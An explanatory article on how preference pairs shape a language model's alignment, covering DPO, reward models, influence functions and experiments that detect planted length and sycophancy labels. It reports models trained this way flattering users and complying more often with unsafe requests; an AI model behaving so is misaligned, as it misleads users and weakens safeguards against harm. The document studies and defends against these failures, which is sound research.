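# Which preference examples change a model's alignment behavior, and how to find them

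## Preference pairs and what it means for one to matter

Developers usually train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers then teaches it to respond to requests. In preference training, which comes next, the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. This stage shapes much of what users notice about an assistant, such as which requests it refuses and how readily it agrees with them.

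Dolci, the open preference dataset behind the Olmo models, holds about 260,000 comparisons, according to *Predictive data debugging* by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Ai2, the institute that builds Olmo, quotes the Goodfire team's remark that such a dataset "is effectively 'programming' the model", although nobody can inspect or debug the program by reading it. The practical problem is to find the comparisons that change the trained model's behavior, so that someone can keep, fix or delete them.

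### One pair

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Suppose a user has written a first novel in three weeks, hasn't revised it, and asks whether literary agents will love it when they receive it tomorrow. One response congratulates the user and says they will. The other also congratulates the user but advises revising first, because agents seldom reconsider a manuscript they have turned down. An annotator chooses the second, franker response, and the first is marked as rejected. The pair doesn't record whether the annotator made that choice because of the response's honesty, its practical detail, or just its length.

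Preference datasets differ a good deal in who chooses between responses and what instructions they follow. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) compares three widely used ones. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers selected the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users on an open platform, usually between answers from two different models. For Community Alignment, a dataset meant to capture diverse values, annotators in five countries compared four responses at a time. The novelist's two answers could plausibly get opposite labels in two of these datasets without anyone making a mistake.

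### From a label to a loss

To learn from labels like this, training needs a formula that links them to numbers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

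The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability. A score therefore has no meaning by itself.

Real preferences do not always fit a single score per response. With such scores, if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A must lead C by exactly 2. People's choices can break that rule even when they contain no cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a larger model cannot remove the resulting error, because the error comes from assuming that single scores exist. Training then finds the closest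 set of preferences that scores can express, and Pukdee and colleagues showed that frequent comparisons have more influence on the result. The fitted model can therefore still disagree with a carefully chosen label.

A reward model is a network that learns the scores from preference pairs. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\phi$ for the network's parameters. The loss on one pair is

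$$\ell_R=-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is reversed. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning then tunes the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, normally the SFT model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: for any given reward, the best language model under that penalty is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two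 models' probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both responses share the prompt, so the extra term cancels in the difference, leaving

$$m=\beta\,\big[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)\big],\qquad \rho(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),\qquad \ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the frozen reference model. Their log-ratio, $\rho(y)$, is positive when training has made the response more probable. The quantity $m$ is the implicit margin: how much more the trained model, relative to its reference model, favors the chosen response over the rejected one. (An explicit margin is the difference between two scores from an outside reward model.)

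The implicit margin can be positive even when the chosen response is less probable than the rejected one, because the reference model may have strongly favored the rejected one. Wills and colleagues add that both responses can lose probability while the margin rises, provided the rejected one loses more. Comparisons of margins across training runs also need to account for the factor $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 2 means that the log-ratio between the responses has moved by 20, which is only 0.1 per token (word piece) over a 200-token answer.

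### How hard each pair pulls

Training changes the parameters in small steps along the gradient of the loss. The derivative of $\sigma(m)$ is $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, so the derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$. The reference model is frozen, which means that only the two $\pi_\theta$ terms in the margin contribute when the parameters move. Multiplying the pieces together gives one pair's gradient:

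$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down in proportion to $1-\sigma(m)$, the pair's gradient weight.

| Implicit margin | Probability the model gives the label, $\sigma(m)$ | Gradient weight, $1-\sigma(m)$ | Loss |
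|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 2.13 |

A pair that the model ranks against its label by a margin of 2 carries about seven times the weight of a pair that it ranks correctly by the same margin. This difference develops during training. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes that every pair begins with a margin of zero and a weight of one half, because the model and its reference are identical at the start. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate when they tried a naive version without the weighting.

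The size of the update also depends on the bracket in the formula, which is the difference between two gradients. When the two responses are nearly identical, these gradients nearly cancel, so even a weight of 0.88 changes the model very little.

An easy pair is one that the model already ranks as its label does, by a wide margin, so training on it barely changes the model. An ambiguous pair is one where informed people disagree about which response is better or see little difference between them. A mislabeled pair has its chosen and rejected responses swapped, judged by the standard the dataset is meant to teach.

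DPO makes no allowance for that last kind. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) describes it as treating every reported comparison as correct, and in the paper's experiments the quality of DPO-trained models fell steadily as the share of flipped labels grew. The table shows one reason to expect this. If the model has already learned to prefer frank advice to flattery, a novelist pair with its label reversed gets a weight near 0.88 and pushes the model toward flattery with almost full force. A correct pair that teaches something the model has not yet learned can have the same margin and weight, so the margin can't be used to tell the two apart.

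### With the pair and without it

A gradient describes one step of training. Whether a pair mattered is a question about the finished model, and the usual definition is counterfactual: train once with the pair, train again without it, and compare. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, write this leave-one-out effect for a pair $d$ in a training set $D$ as

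$$\text{effect}(d)=v\big(\theta_{D}\big)-v\big(\theta_{D\setminus\{d\}}\big)$$

where $\theta_D$ stands for the model trained on all of $D$, $\theta_{D\setminus\{d\}}$ for the model trained on everything except $d$, and $v$ for whatever measure of the model one cares about. If higher values of $v$ are better, a positive effect means that the pair helped. For a loss, where lower is better, the two terms change places.

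The definition is simple but infeasible to apply directly. It requires one training run per pair, plus one on the full data for comparison, or roughly 260,000 runs for Dolci. Even that would not be enough, because training involves chance. The order of the batches, for instance, changes the result. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of the field, explains that the runs must be repeated and averaged, and that the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many runs. The effect of one pair among hundreds of thousands is probably much smaller than the difference between two runs on identical data.

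Researchers therefore estimate a single pair's effect with methods that need less compute, such as influence functions, and retrain only to check the effect of removing a whole batch of pairs at once. Retraining this way measures the group's effect, which may not match the effects of its individual pairs.

### Why group effects do not add up

If a dataset contains fifty near-copies of the novelist pair, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, because the model can learn the same thing from the other forty-nine. Each leave-one-out effect is close to zero, and so is their sum, but removing all fifty might make the model noticeably more flattering.

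Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, worked out an exact version of this for linear regression, a setting simple enough to solve on paper. Let a data point appear $c$ times, and let $h$ be its leverage, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the point pulls the fitted line toward itself. Removing all the copies has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-c\,h}$$

times the effect of removing one. With two copies and a leverage of 0.3 the ratio is 3.5, where simple addition would give 2. With three copies it is 21. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also describe cancellation, in which removing two points together shifts the result less than removing one of them alone, even though each has a positive effect by itself. Language models are far from linear regression, and the exact numbers do not carry over. But if addition fails in the simplest case there is, no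 one should take it for granted in a harder one. In their survey, Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related examples generally have a joint effect larger than the sum of their separate effects.

Standard influence functions nevertheless estimate a group's effect by adding up its examples' individual scores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, trace this to the first-order approximation behind these functions, which treats each example's effect as linear and independent of the others. For each of seven tasks, they picked 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on the selection. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average result of 57.3, below the 63.0 from choosing at random. When they penalized candidates that overlapped with examples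 already picked, the average rose to 66.9. The highest-scoring examples tend to resemble one another, so choosing by individual score alone can fill the selection with redundant examples.

Redundancy also makes it hard to remove a behavior by deleting examples. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes attempts to remove behaviors from Olmo by filtering its SFT data. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet deleting the 10% of documents that attribution methods selected did not reduce how often the model told users that their feelings are valid. Some other behaviors, such as presenting both sides of an issue, appeared even after training on coding problems alone. These experiments used example answers rather than preference pairs, in which a label can push directly against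 a behavior, so they only suggest that filtering preference data might fail too.

### What a pair can move

The leave-one-out formula doesn't specify $v$, and a pair's effect depends heavily on the choice of $v$. Three common choices are the loss on held-out pairs, a judged win rate, and the rate of one specific behavior.

Held-out loss is the DPO loss on pairs that the model did not train on. It is precise and takes little compute to measure, and it concerns how the model ranks answers that somebody else wrote. It can get worse even as the average held-out margin improves. When Zhang and colleagues trained small models on the pairs with the highest influence estimates, the average margin kept rising, while the loss fell at first and then rose. For example, two pairs with margins of 0.5 each have an average loss of 0.47. If the margins change to 4 and −1, the average margin triples but the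 average loss rises to 0.67, because increasing an already large margin reduces the loss by almost nothing. Averages can also hide changes in individual pairs. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) tracked individual held-out pairs through successive rounds of DPO. When training on harmlessness came before training on helpfulness in HH-RLHF, the mean margin changed by only 0.013, but 47.5% of the pairs improved and most of the rest got worse.

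A judged win rate measures how often a person, or more commonly another language model, prefers the model's own answers to a baseline model's. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) plots win rate against DPO loss and shows that, for some settings of a model, a lower loss comes with a lower win rate. Wills and colleagues make the related point that ranking given responses correctly does not show that a model generates better ones.

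The rate of a specific behavior, such as refusing dangerous requests or flattering the user, is a still narrower measure, and it can worsen while all the others look fine. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) used DPO to train models solely to refuse unsafe prompts. The loss fell as it should, but the refusal rate dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each label was defensible, but for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. Lowering the probability of the rejected response therefore also lowered the probability of similar refusals, including the chosen one, and some of that probability shifted to compliant responses.

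Ordinary preference data can produce the same kind of split. Goodfire found that DPO on Dolci, and on a second open dataset, Tulu 3, raised general performance but weakened the models' resistance to certain harmful requests. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* describes a separate experiment in which researchers flagged the pairs they believed had caused such a change in OLMo 2 7B, removed them and retrained the model. Harmful compliance fell by 63% with no loss of general performance. As a group, those pairs mattered a great deal for refusals but hardly at all for general quality.

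A single pair might improve a model on one measure and make it worse on another, such as flattery. Suppose a user states something true and the annotator chooses the response that agrees. The label is right, and the pair may well improve held-out loss and win rate, but it also rewards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, then subtracted how often it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of it came from cases where agreement was appropriate, but where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. They suggest that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for the right reason and still teach a model to associate agreement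 with reward more broadly. This is a reasonable conjecture, but they only analyzed the labels and did not retrain models without the pairs in question.

The answer also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their selection experiments that a pair which benefits one model may harm another, so a list of "good pairs" is hard to reuse across training runs. An influence score is any estimate of how a pair's presence in training changes performance. Each score therefore applies to a particular model and a particular target set, which is the set of held-out examples or prompts that define the behavior to be explained. The novelist pair, for example, could have scores of opposite sign for a target set of general questions and one of prompts from users seeking praise.

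## Scoring pairs by their gradients

Retraining once for every pair is infeasible, but influence functions use calculus to estimate the result from a single trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to measure how much one observation changes an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning, and many current gradient-based scores build on that version.

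### From a change in weight to a score

Deleting a pair is an abrupt change, while calculus works with gradual ones. The derivation therefore begins by giving one pair slightly more or less weight. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss over the $n$ training pairs, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimize it. With an extra weight $\epsilon$ on the pair $d$, training instead minimizes

$$L(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(d;\theta)$$

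and ends at a slightly different minimum, $\theta_\epsilon$. Setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ cancels the pair's share of the average, which is the same as deleting it.

At the new minimum the slope of this sum is zero:

$$\nabla L(\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(d;\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

The slope of $L$ was also zero at $\hat\theta$, and near that point it grows in proportion to the distance moved. The factor of proportionality is the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Putting $H(\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta)$ in place of $\nabla L(\theta_\epsilon)$, and taking the pair's own gradient at $\hat\theta$, gives the shift:

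$$\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta\approx-\epsilon\,H^{-1}g_d,\qquad g_d=\nabla\ell(d;\hat\theta)$$

The remaining step connects this shift to the target set. Let $g_T$ be the gradient of the loss on that set. A small movement of the parameters changes the target loss by the dot product of $g_T$ and the movement, so the extra weight changes it by $-\epsilon\,g_T^{\top}H^{-1}g_d$. The influence score is

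$$I(d)=g_T^{\top}H^{-1}g_d$$

Deleting the pair raises the target loss by about $I(d)/n$, so a positive score means the pair helps. Koh and Liang and several later papers put a minus sign in front of the formula, so in their work a positive score means the pair is harmful.

### How curvature can reverse a ranking

The inverse Hessian takes by far the most computation of any part of the formula, but leaving it out can make the scores less accurate, as a model with two parameters shows. Suppose the first parameter controls how long the answers are, and thousands of training pairs affect it. The second controls how frank they are, and few pairs affect it. The training loss then curves sharply in the first direction and gently in the second, say with $H=\mathrm{diag}(4,\,0.5)$. Let the target gradient be $(1,1)$, so that the same small change in either parameter would improve results on the target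 set equally.

| Pair | Gradient | Plain dot product with $(1,1)$ | With the inverse Hessian, $\mathrm{diag}(0.25,\,2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, about length | $(1,\,0)$ | 1 | 0.25 |
| B, about frankness | $(0,\,0.5)$ | 0.5 | 1 |

By the plain dot product, pair A matters twice as much as pair B, but with the inverse Hessian it matters a quarter as much. Deleting pair A barely moves the first parameter because the many other pairs about length hold it in place. Little else holds the second parameter in place, so deleting pair B moves it further, even though B's gradient is half as large. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the other training points' "resistance" to the removal.

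They also show this on real data, with a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a test image of a 7, even though many actually made recognition worse.

The plain dot product still correctly gives the effect of one small step of gradient descent. One such step on pair A lowers the target loss twice as much as one on pair B. That ratio changes only when training continues on the other pairs and pulls the first parameter back.

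### The form for preference pairs

For a reward model, $g_d$ is the gradient of the loss $\ell_R$. Write $s$ for the model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. Then

$$g_d=-\big(1-\sigma(s)\big)\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_w)-\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_l)\big]$$

The DPO gradient has the same shape, with log-probabilities in place of scores. Let $b_d=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ be the difference between the gradients of the two responses. If the target set consists of $N$ preference pairs and the target measure is their average DPO loss, the score becomes

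$$I(d)=\beta^2\,\big(1-\sigma(m_d)\big)\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(1-\sigma(m_j)\big)\;b_j^{\top}H^{-1}b_d$$

Zhang and colleagues write this expression without the Hessian. What the two responses share largely cancels in $b_d$, so the score depends on whether the direction in which they differ aligns with the corresponding directions in the target set.

The target pairs carry gradient weights too. Suppose the model ranks 90 of 100 target pairs correctly by a margin of 2 and the other 10 wrongly by the same margin. Those 10 pairs then have about 45% of the total weight. This is sensible if they reflect what the model has yet to learn, but it also makes labeling errors in the target set more harmful, because a good model tends to rank a mislabeled pair against its label, which gives that pair a large weight.

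Koh and Liang give a similar formula for altering a training example instead of deleting it, which helps in deciding whether to fix a label or drop the pair. Fixing the label swaps the two responses and changes the gradient from $-\beta(1-\sigma(m))\,b_d$ to $+\beta\,\sigma(m)\,b_d$, a difference of $\beta\,b_d$ at any margin. To a first approximation, swapping therefore has $1/(1-\sigma(m))$ times the effect of deleting. At a margin of −2, the ratio is 1.1, so deleting a bad pair that the model never learned to fit achieves almost as much as correcting it. At a margin of +2, where the model has fit the bad label, correcting it has about eight times the effect of deleting the pair.

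### Assumptions that large networks break

The derivation requires a loss that curves upward in every direction and a model trained to the minimum of that loss. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) points out that the loss surfaces of these networks are often flat or curve downward in some directions, and that developers rarely train to convergence. A preference loss may also have no minimum, because $-\log\sigma(m)$ never reaches zero and a model that can rank every training pair as labeled can keep lowering the loss by widening the margins.

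A flat direction also means the Hessian has no inverse. The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry. Too much damping removes the information the Hessian supplies. In the two-parameter example, any $\lambda$ above 3 ranks pair A first again, as the plain dot product does.

The approximation can still be accurate for small models despite these problems. Koh and Liang applied it, with damping, to an image classifier with 2,616 parameters that had not converged, and the predicted changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes after actual retraining. The match is worse for larger networks. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match retraining poorly. They describe them as approximating, roughly, how the trained model would shift if one example's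 weight changed while a penalty kept the model close to its present parameters and predictions. Such a score may be of little use for predicting the result of a fresh training run, in which the model could develop quite differently from an early point.

Even a perfect estimate of the leave-one-out effect would be sensitive to the randomness of training and would miss the joint effects of similar pairs.

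### Approximations and their costs

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) scored pairs for a reward model whose underlying model has 8 billion parameters. They trained it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, in this case about 42 million parameters. Even for these, the full Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries and take up about 7,000 terabytes. Most attempts to score preference pairs restrict the gradients to such added parameters and then also approximate the Hessian.

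The simplest approximation replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves a plain dot product of gradients, often called gradient similarity. Even this takes time, because every pair needs its own gradient. Zhang and colleagues needed about ten hours on one H100 GPU to score 5,000 pairs against 3,000 target pairs with a one-billion-parameter model.

Conjugate gradient accounts for curvature without forming the full Hessian. It solves $(H+\lambda I)\,u=g_T$ for $u$ iteratively. Each step needs only the product of the Hessian and a vector, which takes about as much computation per example as a gradient does. The score of any training pair is then the dot product of $u$ with that pair's gradient. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) applies this method to the 1.2 million LoRA parameters of a small reward model, with a damping of 0.01.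 To save computation, its algorithm estimates the Hessian from a new batch of 20 training examples at every step. Conjugate gradient assumes that the matrix stays the same from step to step, so the solutions may be rough.

*DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids the search. It replaces the second derivatives with products of ordinary gradients, a standard substitution for losses of this type. The damped Hessian of each layer then becomes an average of simple matrices, one per training example. Inverting this average is hard, but a short formula gives the inverse of each matrix, so DataInf averages the inverses instead. The result can differ from the true inverse. For example, the average of 1 and 9 is 5, whose inverse is 0.2, while the average of their inverses is about 0.56. Kwon and colleagues prove that the worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in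 a layer, so they recommend the method for LoRA, where layers are small.

DataInf needs little besides dot products between gradients, so Min and colleagues compress the gradients first. They shuffle the entries of each gradient, flip signs at random and add up the entries in about 65,000 equal-sized bins. This approximately preserves dot products and shrinks one gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, storage falls from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes. Computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, compared with 28.8 hours for ordinary DataInf, which has to compute them twice because it can't store them. Scoring then took 92 seconds. In their experiments, the compressed version found planted errors about as well as the original. *LoRIF* (2026) describes storing or recomputing gradients as a general bottleneck for repeated queries over a large dataset,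 separate from the Hessian.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates each layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has nearly 17 million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have about 280 trillion entries, compared with about 34 million in the two small matrices together. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters and found it about as accurate as the older step-by-step methods and much faster. They studied only the pretraining data and left preference training as an open problem.

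*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a method for selecting instruction-tuning examples, starts from the training process instead of the final minimum. It trains the model on a random 5% of the data, saves a checkpoint after each of four epochs, and adds up how much a step on each candidate would lower the target loss at each checkpoint. Language models usually train with the Adam optimizer, which rescales each parameter's step by its recent gradients, so LESS compares the target gradient with the candidate's Adam step instead of its raw gradient. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) summarizes the score as the average cosine similarity between the target gradient and the Adam step over the saved checkpoints.

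Cosine similarity compares the directions of gradients and ignores their lengths. Xia and colleagues chose it for LESS because short answers had larger gradients in their setting, so dot products favored short examples and made the selection worse. With preference pairs, the weight $1-\sigma(m)$ changes only the length of a pair's raw gradient, so cosine similarity between raw gradients gives a pair the model has already learned the same score as an unlearned pair whose gradient points the same way. Short answers also may not have larger gradients in DPO, because DPO adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, while LESS averages the loss over them.

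| Method | Treatment of curvature | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identity Hessian | Ignores it | One gradient per pair; about 10 hours for 5,000 pairs and a 1B model (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Conjugate gradient | Solves for the damped inverse step by step | Many Hessian–vector products for each target gradient, then one gradient per pair |
| DataInf with compressed gradients | Averages one inverse per example, layer by layer | 11.1 hours and 24.4 GB for 100,000 pairs (Min and colleagues) |
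| LESS | Uses Adam's scaling instead | A short training run, then gradients at four checkpoints |
| EK-FAC | Two small matrices per layer | Two passes over the training data, then one gradient per pair |

The times come from different models and implementations, so they only show the order of magnitude and can't be used to rank the methods. There is no settled ranking for accuracy either. To compare several approximations, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether those sentences received the highest scores. K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, did best on all four grammatical patterns, and gradient similarity was the weakest method overall. But the results varied widely with the pattern. For constructions such as "there are few cars", at best 86% of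 the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was only 30%, although an ordinary keyword search found them every time. For facts, the best figure was 35%.

That experiment concerned pretraining. In fine-tuning, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) found EK-FAC only slightly better than gradient similarity at choosing which examples to filter out. Modeling curvature seems to help, but more in some settings than others, and someone with a limited budget could reasonably start with gradient similarity.

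### Finding planted biases in a reward model

Min and colleagues tested influence scores on preference data by planting bad labels and trying to find them. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and swapped 6.56% of the labels so that the longer response became the chosen one. In a second version of the data, they swapped 4.17% of the labels to favor the more sycophantic response, meaning the one that two language models rated as agreeing with or flattering the user more. They then trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each version.

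Each bias had its own target set. The length set contained 2,629 held-out pairs whose chosen response was the shorter one, and the sycophancy set contained 171 pairs whose chosen response was the less sycophantic one. A planted pair should push the model away from the target set for its bias and so get a strongly negative score.

The measure of success was the AUC, the chance that a random planted pair gets a more harmful score than a random other pair. Guessing gives 0.5.

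| Detection method | AUC, length bias | AUC, sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy of the reward model's prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance to the target set's activations (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance to the nearest target pairs' activations | 0.582 | 0.533 |

These are clear improvements, but an AUC of 0.80 still means reviewing many pairs. Min and colleagues report that a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the planted length errors leaves 66.4% of the other pairs unflagged. In a dataset of this size, that threshold flags about 790 planted errors and 4,700 other pairs, so only about one flagged pair in seven is a planted error. For sycophancy, the figure is about one in sixteen. Some of the other flagged pairs probably deserve attention too, since the original labels also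 contain errors.

They also asked two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which response in each pair was more helpful, and counted disagreement with the label as a detection. At the same rate of false alarms, influence scores detected 5.3% more of the length errors and 14.8% more of the sycophancy errors than GPT-4o, and 25.6% and 11.9% more than Gemini. This comparison somewhat favors the influence scores, because the language models were given three examples and a general question about helpfulness, while the scores used a target set selected by the same criterion that defined the planted errors. Both models date from 2024, and a current one might do better. The comparison also lacked a baseline that used only length. A rule that flags every pair with a longer chosen response would catch all the planted length errors, but it would also flag more than half of the sound pairs.

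A check on the original data is more convincing. Min and colleagues trained on the unaltered labels, took the 100 pairs scored as most harmful, and shuffled the order of the responses in each. Four annotators, including two of the paper's authors, then chose the more helpful and honest response without knowing the original label. They judged 100 random pairs the same way.

| Pairs | Annotators reversed the label | Annotators agreed with it | Tie |
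|---|---|---|---|
| Length: 100 most harmful scores | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length: 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy: 100 most harmful scores | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy: 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

Pairs flagged by the length-based score were more than three times as likely to be mislabeled as random pairs. The gain was smaller for sycophancy, partly because annotators judged a third of the random pairs to be mislabeled. In both cases, more than a third of the flagged pairs were labeled correctly, so deleting flagged pairs automatically would throw away many good ones. The scores work well for deciding which pairs a person should review first.

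Min and colleagues also swapped the labels of the most harmful pairs automatically and retrained. When they swapped one and a half times as many labels as they had planted, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 64.1% on pairs whose chosen response was shorter, and from 55.6% to 71.9% on pairs whose chosen response was less sycophantic. A model trained on the original labels scored 58.5% and 62.6%, which suggests that the swaps also removed biases that had been in the data from the start.

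There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The experiments measured accuracy on the same pairs used as target sets, and accuracy on the opposite kind of pair fell by about 7 points for length and 6 for sycophancy. In the length experiment, even the model trained on the original labels ranked only about 49% of all 6,121 held-out pairs correctly, which is no better than chance, so that experiment can't show much about a reward model that works.

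### Choosing the target set

When Min and colleagues changed the target set from pairs with shorter chosen responses to pairs with longer chosen responses, the AUC for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.202. Reversing the second ranking would give 0.798, almost the same as the first result. Annotators had also judged the longer chosen responses in the second set more helpful, so if the scores had mainly tracked helpfulness, both target sets should have exposed the planted errors. The scores seem to have mostly tracked length, the feature used to select the target pairs. The full held-out set, which mixes both kinds of pairs, still worked, though less well than the pairs with shorter chosen responses.

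A target set therefore needs to isolate the behavior in question. The novelist pair should score well against a set of frank answers, but if all the frank answers in the set are also long, a high score may reflect length rather than frankness. One safeguard is to make the chosen response the longer one in about half of the set's pairs.

The size of the target set matters less than the source of its pairs. Performance leveled off at about 50 target pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy, few enough for an expert to label by hand in a day or two. But when Min and colleagues built a target set of 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, which has different kinds of prompts than the training data and responses from a newer model, the AUC for length bias dropped to 0.620, barely above the 0.616 for the reward model's own confidence. Target pairs should ideally come from the same source as the training data,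 or at least have the same kinds of prompts and responses.

A small set of expert labels can also help correct the people who label the rest. In a simulation with HelpSteer2, a fictional expert labeled 432 pairs, and a fictional non-expert labeled 8,218 using the wrong priorities among correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Min and colleagues used influence scores to find which of the non-expert's labels conflicted with the expert's set. Adjusting the non-expert's priorities accordingly raised agreement between the two by 15.8%. The simulation left out that real labelers also differ in how they judge correctness itself.

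The target can be a set of rated answers instead of preference pairs. Paulo and colleagues wanted to explain why a model gave harmful answers, so they sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and had another model rate them. They weighted the gradient of each answer by how far its rating was above or below the average for that question. Features common to all the answers, such as being in English, then largely cancel, as they do in a preference pair. The method suits a language model trained with DPO, because one can write test prompts and rate the answers even without matching pairs. Sindlinger and colleagues also needed a contrast for two of their four grammatical patterns. They found the relevant training data only when they subtracted the score for an incorrect version of a sentence from the score for the correct one.

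Without a trusted target set, one can use each training example as its own target. The score $g_d^{\top}H^{-1}g_d$ estimates how much worse the model would do on the example if it had not trained on it. Koh and Liang swapped 10% of the labels in a spam filter's training data and found that checking examples in order of this score repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss first. However, the score finds unusual examples and doesn't show which behavior they affect.

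A high score also means only that a pair agrees with the target set, including its errors and accidental features. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why they got their best models from pairs with middling scores rather than the highest scores.

### Removing the lowest-scoring pairs

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used scores to prune a public dataset of paired summaries in which people had marked the better one. Because they had very little computing power, they first removed the pairs in which both summaries were longer than 24 tokens and showed the reward model only the summaries, not the original posts. About 8,500 pairs remained. They scored each one against 100 random held-out pairs, removed the training pairs with the worst average scores, retrained a one-billion-parameter model from the same starting point, and tested it on 1,000 other pairs.

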